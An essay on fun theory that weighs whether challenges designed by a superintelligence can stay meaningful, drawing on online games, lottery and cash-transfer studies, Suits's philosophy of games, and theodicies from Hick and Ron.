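If the theory is right, it explains why moderate difficulty often works and gives experimental support to one of Yudkowsky's worries. The machine that tops everyone up to a million dollars is like the game that always gives you the prize. But the theory concerns the link between actions and results as players experience it, so a superintelligence that secretly arranged the results could produce just as much flow. Yudkowsky's objection to such an arrangement doesn't depend on people feeling bored.

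### EverQuest and World of Warcraft

Experiments with tile games last minutes, but players of online role-playing games may spend years in one world and remember what changed. EverQuest (1999) was slow and unforgiving, and World of Warcraft (2004) removed many of the chores. *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a former player's essay, compares EverQuest with Yudkowsky's laws and argues that World of Warcraft lost something valuable by being easier.

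The player's main example is a pair of boots in EverQuest. Getting them meant a long, tedious wait, but players had people to talk to while they waited, and everyone who saw the boots knew what the owner had done to get them. If every player got the boots without the wait, owning them would no longer prove anything. The player thinks each chore was also a chance to meet someone, so removing even a minor one left players with less company.

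Groups had at most six members. Each member had a role and could leave at any time, and groups soon abandoned anyone who freeloaded. About 2,000 people shared a server, but almost nothing a player wanted to do required more than fifty of them, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends in *Dunbar's Function*. The player had chosen a character who could manage alone, in order to advance faster, but came to regret it because a character who was nearly useless without a group would have been more fun.

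Dying in the game could erase hours of progress. The loss made the player swear and throw things, but it was probably no worse than hitting your thumb with a hammer. The player thinks this penalty was about right, enough to make people careful without ruining their lives. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends this kind of proportionate penalty.

The essay is based on one person's fond memory. Its author admits that they might have felt the same about World of Warcraft if they had been born five years later, and knows little about the penalty for dying in that game. Most players chose the easier game. World of Warcraft had about twelve million subscribers at its peak in 2010, while EverQuest never had much more than half a million. Those figures don't settle which game was better to live in, because a game can attract people by being easy to start and still give them less to remember. But a designer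 who brought back all the chores would be overriding the choice of millions of players because of one person's nostalgia.

World of Warcraft's later history suggests a compromise, which is to offer harder and easier versions side by side. In 2019 Blizzard reopened the game roughly as it had been in 2006, with the slower travel and many of the old inconveniences, and large numbers of people went back. In 2023 it added servers on which a character who dies can never be played there again, though the player may move it to an ordinary server. The easier version stayed open throughout. Some players will therefore choose a harder world even when an easier one is available, and an archipelago of communities depends on people making that choice. Nobody risked more than a character and some months of work, so this is better evidence for harsh rules in games than for zones where people can die.

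### People who need the money less

Players can leave any of these worlds and go back to their jobs. Lottery winners come closer to not needing a job. Because a lottery picks winners at random, researchers can compare them fairly with people who bought similar tickets and won little or nothing.

In a 2017 study of Swedish lottery players, the economist David Cesarini and colleagues found that a prize of one million kronor, roughly $100,000, lowered a winner's pre-tax earnings by only about 11,000 kronor a year. The reduction began at once, lasted for years and was similar for men and women. Most winners kept working but took part of their prize as free time.

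Yudkowsky relied on older studies in which lottery winners were hardly happier than other people. The best known, from 1978, had only 22 winners. In 2020 Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini published a survey of a much larger group of Swedish players, taken 5 to 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

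This is mildly good news for a designer, because the winners didn't fall into despair for lack of necessity or stop valuing their good fortune after a few months. But the money raised their overall satisfaction with life more than their day-to-day enjoyment of it. The researchers traced much of the gain in satisfaction to how people felt about their finances, which suggests that relief from worry can last.

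In one cash-transfer trial, OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the others and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They didn't move into noticeably better jobs. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains were gone by the second year.

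Danaher cited earlier trials of this kind as evidence that people would keep making an effort without jobs. The newer results fit his claim, but the trials can prove little. The participants knew the payments would end after three years, so giving up work entirely would have been reckless. Few people could live comfortably on $1,000 a month anyway.

The Swedish prizes are a better test because they were permanent and sometimes large. But the winners' work was as useful as before. A nurse who won a million kronor and kept her job still had patients who needed her and friends who were busy during the day. Her choice is evidence about what someone does when she needs her wages less but other people still need her work just as much.

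## The objection that designed challenge defeats itself

A nurse who keeps her job after winning the lottery treats illnesses that nobody invented to keep her busy. In a solved world, somebody would have chosen, or at least allowed, almost every difficulty. Bostrom's summary of *Deep Utopia* opens with a greyhound that has caught the mechanical lure, and asks what the dog would do with it. People in a designed world would have a further problem, because they would know before they started that what they were chasing was artificial.

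Critics conclude that designed challenge defeats itself. They can have at least five different arguments in mind, and some are much better than others.

### Effort when the result is free

The simplest argument is that people make an effort only to get a result, and in a solved world they can have any result without effort, so effort there is pointless.

The premise about why people make an effort is false for many goals. Someone who wants to climb a mountain can't achieve that by taking a helicopter to the summit. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* quotes Suits making the same point about winning: "one cannot (really) win the game unless one plays it". A card player who cheats to get the pot has changed his goal from winning to getting money.

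In a later talk, which Mitchell quotes, Suits imagined a football team obsessed with labour-saving devices. The players decide to slaughter every team that appears on the field, after which they can score touchdowns effortlessly whenever they like but are no longer playing football.

A critic could ask why anyone should want to climb a mountain as well as be at the summit. The climber might say that she enjoys climbing, or that she values doing something hard, as Hurka does. These reasons are as good as the ones people give for most of what they want. For example, people want to eat dinner even when a drip could feed them, and hardly anyone asks them to justify it.

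Animals don't always stop working for something when they can get it for free. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky mentions a claim that animals would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, and admits that it may be bogus. But psychologists have observed something similar since the 1960s. Rats, pigeons and several other species will often work for food while the same food sits in a dish beside them, although domestic cats mostly prefer the dish. The animals may just be keeping track of where food comes from, so this is poor evidence that they value effort.

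The argument does work for goals that are only about results. Someone who just wants the view should take the helicopter, and nobody with a tap needs to carry water from a well. If a person cared only about results, a solved world would give her all of them and leave her nothing to strive for. She could still enjoy pleasure, beauty and her friends, but no designer could give her a challenge she would see any reason to accept.

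### Whose success it is

Suppose the climber does want to go up on foot, and a superintelligence picks her a mountain that it knows she will just manage to climb. A critic could object to this.

1. The planner set the difficulty, knowing that she would succeed.
2. A success belongs to whoever arranged for it to happen.
3. Therefore her success belongs to the planner.

Teachers design challenges for their pupils all the time. A piano teacher picks a piece that she expects her pupil to master in about three weeks. If he does, her credit for teaching him well doesn't reduce his credit for learning the piece. Game designers also decide how hard a game will be, and Mitchell quotes Suits's view that drawing a game's lines skilfully is "the very essence of the gamewright's craft". Basketball players still get credit for the points they score, even though someone else set the height of the hoop.

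A planner's knowing what will happen does not by itself spoil your achievement, just as a correct forecast does not spoil a weightlifter's. Yudkowsky argues in *Free to Optimize* that your future can depend on you even if physics determines it, because you are part of physics. You lose the credit when a planner would have secured the same result whatever you did, as with a machine that would bring you up to a million dollars however much you had, and so gives you the last $250.

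A superintelligence could nearly guarantee your success without giving you the answer. A piano teacher often misjudges what a student can manage, but the machine might choose, from a million puzzles, one that you will solve after two hours' work. If you were going to give up after ten minutes, it would have predicted that and chosen an easier one. You would solve your puzzle however little you tried, so solving it would be nothing to be proud of.

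The difficulty of the puzzle would still depend on you, though. Some computerised exams similarly follow a right answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one, so strong and weak candidates both get roughly half their questions right. The score depends on how hard the questions were. Likewise, someone whose challenges always fit her perfectly could take pride in the level she had reached.

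Many people also want a real chance of failing. A designer can provide one by setting challenges that are the same for everyone, as mountains are, and letting people choose which to attempt. Some would choose one that is too hard and have to turn back. The objection therefore applies only to a designer who guarantees success.

In *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy*, the philosopher Netanel Ron (2026) suggests that God may have planned all of history in minute detail, and that people can still be "mini creators" who share in making the world. He thinks they share in it more fully when they start their own projects and work out how to complete them than when they follow foolproof instructions. He thinks sharing in creation could be meaningful even if nobody has free will, though probably not if God directly causes every event, because an action has to come from the person in some way.

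That is a sensible place to draw the line. Ron is less convincing when he reasons that if God couldn't make people free, unfree creation is the most significant kind available to them, since the best kind available might still not be worth much.

### Whether people have to forget

Suits himself doubted that people could live by games once they realised what they were doing. Early in *The Grasshopper*, the hero describes a recurring dream in which everyone is playing elaborate games while believing they are going about their ordinary lives. As soon as he convinces someone that they are playing a game, that person ceases to exist.

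The doubt returns at the end of the book, in a passage that Mitchell quotes. Some of the utopians decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are "merely games". They start to delude themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than those built by computers. They persuade others, and eventually outlaw the computers. In time, everybody believes that carpentry and science are vitally necessary, and games once again just fill the gaps between serious tasks.

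The argument behind this story is that people can't devote their lives to something they believe is only a game, and that Suits's utopia offers them nothing else. They can therefore strive wholeheartedly only if they don't know they are playing games. Research Outreach (2020), in an article on Deborah Vossen's work, says Suits leaves a choice between oblivion and delusion. A designer who shares Yudkowsky's objection to secret safety nets can't choose delusion.

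But people can be absorbed in something without holding a false belief about it. If you remind a chess player in the middle of a game that her king is a piece of wood, she will go back to thinking about her move. Readers cry over Anna Karenina although they know she never lived. Alexander's Napoleon, by contrast, would have no reason to go on freezing outside Moscow once he learned that he was in a simulation. So a designer can test whether a challenge depends on people forgetting what it is by reminding them and seeing whether they carry on.

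Suits's story also conflates several things, only some of which are delusions. Someone can prefer a house that people built because she cares who built it, just as she can prefer a clumsy letter from a friend to an elegant one from a stranger. A town can openly ban building machines because its members enjoy building. They are deluded only if they come to believe they would freeze without their carpenters.

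Still, Suits was worried about whole lives, and a chess player has a life outside chess in which other things matter. Nobody knows how she would take the reminder if she had only games. It would probably be hardest on people who had spent decades being useful, while their grandchildren might not understand why anyone wanted carpentry to be necessary. Suits's doubt is a serious objection to a utopia that offers only games, but a much weaker one to a utopia where people also have children, friends and promises to keep.

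Vossen hopes to avoid the choice through what Suits called "really magnificent games". She proposes that life is a game whose goal is "being-in-the-zone", a state of mind in which people contemplate goods such as truth, beauty and love. The obstacles are also mental, and include thoughts rooted in guilt or in a sense of being special. Players try to think and speak well, and then share the game so that others can reach the same state.

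This would give people a goal they didn't have to forget was artificial. But if the goal is a state of mind, a superintelligence could presumably produce it directly, and the players would be in the same position as a first-time visitor to utopia, able to have the result without effort. Vossen could reply that the state counts only if people reach it through their own effort. In that case, much of its value comes from how they reach it, and it isn't clear why climbing an ordinary mountain wouldn't be enough. She describes her own research into the rules of such games as still at an early stage.

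### Whether a cure destroys something good

Critics of those who praise struggle argue that if struggling against hardship is valuable, then anyone who ends real suffering also destroys something valuable, because the struggle against it ends too. A defender of challenge would then have a reason to leave some diseases uncured.

Yudkowsky's distinction between goals about a final state and goals about the whole course of events answers this objection. Curing cancer is a goal about a final state, and in *Free to Optimize* he says he wouldn't care whether he or an AI did it. Suits took a similar view of most of what we call work. The Marginalian quotes his remark that the ideal of prudence, like that of preventive medicine, is "its own extinction".

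One way to tell the two kinds of problem apart is to ask whether anyone would want the problem back after solving it. Chess players set up the pieces again after a game, but when doctors had eradicated smallpox, nobody proposed releasing it to give another generation the satisfaction of eradicating it.

It also matters who is harmed by the struggle. A climber risks her own frostbite, whereas a cancer researcher's sense of purpose comes from a disease that kills about ten million people a year. However much she values that purpose, she can't ask her patients to stay ill to preserve it.

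Sometimes people care about both a result and achieving it themselves. People living under a dictator, for example, want to be free and may also want to have freed themselves. A superintelligence that removed the dictator overnight would deprive them of an achievement that their grandchildren might have celebrated every year. But the people in his prisons would keep suffering until he was gone, and while anyone is suffering against their will, the result should come first.

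The critics are right that something good is lost, as Hurka also accepts. But keeping a good thing can do more harm than losing it, so the argument is no reason to delay a cure.

### Whether our world is already such a plan

Theologians' defences of God's goodness, called theodicies, often rely on the value of struggle. If a good designer might plan hardship for people, perhaps God has already done so in our world.

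The British philosopher John Hick developed one of the best-known versions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*, he was a law student until a powerful religious experience turned him towards theology. He saw the world as a place of "soul-making", in which immature people grow into the moral and spiritual beings that God wants them to become. He thought sceptics pictured God as a man building a cage for a pet, which he would naturally make as comfortable as possible.

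Hick (1963), in *Philosophy of Religion*, imagines a world without any pain. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, and a robbed bank's safe would refill with another million dollars. A climber who fell would float to the ground. Gravity would work only some of the time, so scientists would have no lasting laws of nature to discover. Without danger or need, people couldn't be brave or generous. Hick concludes that such a world might be very pleasant but would be the worst possible one for developing character.

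Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. He also wants stable rules and thinks a world that catches everyone who falls would be bad for people. But he denies that our world looks like the work of someone trying to help, which is why LessWrong calls fun theory part of "the fully general answer to religious theodicy".

He explains why in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008). When he believed in God as a child, he never expected God to fetch him lemonade from the refrigerator, and he doesn't think a friendly superintelligence would have to produce a banana whenever someone asked. But he did expect God to step in if things got bad enough. Loving parents who want their toddler to become self-reliant still won't let the child get run over by a car. Our world has no such limit, and its dangers can be greater than people can cope with. A twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to escape death, however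 clever he was.

This reasoning could have favoured religion. As one reader of Yudkowsky's series pointed out, if someone worked out what a good designer would do and the answer matched our world, that would be evidence for God.

Hick's comparison also leaves out the worlds in between. In a world with ordinary gravity where broken spines soon heal, climbers still need courage, their friends can still help them, and physicists still have laws to study. Hick says that a world without our particular trials "would have to contain others instead". That may be true, but the others could be far milder. *God and the Problem of Evil* reaches a similar conclusion, accepting Hick's premises about souls but denying that they justify the type or amount of evil we see.

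Hick's view also creates a problem for anyone who wants to improve society. He holds that virtue earned by resisting temptation is worth more than virtue God could have built into people, though he presents this as a basic value judgement that argument can't establish. Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, grants him the judgement and imagines scoring moral growth from 0 to 100. Suppose a better society lets its children start at 10. If the head start makes their eventual virtue less valuable, Hick should oppose the improvement. If it doesn't, he has to explain why God didn't start everyone at 99.

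A designer avoids this problem because she doesn't have to justify existing hardship. She can reduce it as far as she likes, as long as people still have something worth doing.

Ron tries to justify all the evil in the world. He starts from Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century Italian rabbi, who thought people placed in a perfect world would feel the shame of a beggar accepting charity. Ron objects that God could have made people who felt no shame, and that a perfect world with a little shame would still be better than so much evil. He suggests instead that God left the world unfinished so that people could help create it. The worse the world is at the start, the more they achieve by putting it right, just as a yo-yo trick is more impressive the further the string has unwound.

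For the same reason, Ron's God doesn't give people "plot armour", the protection an author gives characters who must survive until a later chapter. With it, their safety would be a gift rather than an achievement. The theory even covers the hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering before humans existed, provided that somebody eventually ends the evils that hurt those animals.

But those animals gained nothing from the later achievement, and Ron has to add that God could compensate them in an afterlife or through reincarnation. A superintelligence couldn't honestly promise either. If it made the world worse so that people could be proud of repairing it, some would suffer for the sake of others' achievement. Ron notes that God may be entitled to do things to us that we may not do to each other, perhaps because he is our parent and creator or because he knows us so well. A superintelligence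 might know us equally well, but since people built it, it could hardly claim a parent's authority.

Ron intends his theory to show that God could exist alongside any finite amount of suffering, not to predict how much there should be. So even if he succeeds, he gives no reason to think that our world is actually planned. The history he describes also ends where fun theory begins, with a utopia of "unalloyed bliss" that people only have to maintain. God could destroy it so people could build another, but Ron thinks God has reason not to, because people achieve more if what they build lasts.

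Hemmingsen explains that Hick's God keeps an "epistemic distance", staying hidden because people who met infinite power and goodness face to face would be too overwhelmed to come to know him freely. A superintelligence could likewise stay in the background to avoid overshadowing people. But it could also tell them who had set the rules and let them ask for different ones, whereas nobody living in our world agreed to the plan for it, if there was one.

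### Work that others depend on

None of this helps someone who doesn't care whether her struggles are planned and just wants to be of use. Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom, in describing a solved world, overlooks how meaning and values in human life are "intrinsically tied to work". Work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves, and he sees a risk that a world dominated by autonomous machines would leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas. If meaning depends on work and nobody in a solved world has work that needs doing, life there will lack meaning however good the games are.

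The strength of this argument depends on what people get from work. They may get the chance to develop their abilities by making something difficult. Agatonović cites Karl Marx's *Grundrisse*, where Marx gives composing music as an example of really free work and insists that it takes intense exertion. Composers and cabinetmakers could still work like that in a solved world. In *The German Ideology*, which Agatonović also cites, Marx and Engels imagine a society in which a person can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and write criticism after dinner without ever becoming a hunter or a critic. That society sounds a lot like Danaher's world of amateurs.

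Other people's needs pose a harder problem. In notes from 1844, Marx described the pleasure of knowing that something you made had satisfied another person's need. A carpenter in a solved world would lose much of this pleasure, because a machine would have supplied an equally good cupboard if she hadn't made one. On Metz's theory, her life would also lose much of its meaning.

One reply is that most workers are replaceable already. If a cashier quits, the shop hires somebody else within a week or two and the customers hardly notice. She can still be proud of having served them, because she was the one who did it. By that standard, a baker in a solved world also does some good whenever his neighbours eat his bread. But the cashier's work saves another person from having to do it, while the baker only takes the place of a machine with no feelings.

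Agatonović's premise is too strong. If meaning always required work, a person too disabled ever to do any would have a meaningless life, and few people who love such a person would agree. But a weaker premise is enough for the objection: many adults get much of their meaning from being needed, and they would be needed less.

A designer could respond by leaving some needs for people to meet, such as climbers' need for rescue. But people need you only if they would be worse off without you, so no design can make everyone completely secure and also let people depend on one another for their safety. Of the five arguments, this one is the strongest against a solved world.

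The damage is smaller where people choose to depend on each other. Two climbers on a rope can each save the other's life, and both agreed to the risk before they set out. Three string players who want to perform with a friend need that friend to turn up, even if a machine plays the cello better. A solved world could contain many such arrangements, but they would not quite replace the meaning a surgeon found in helping people who had never chosen to be ill.
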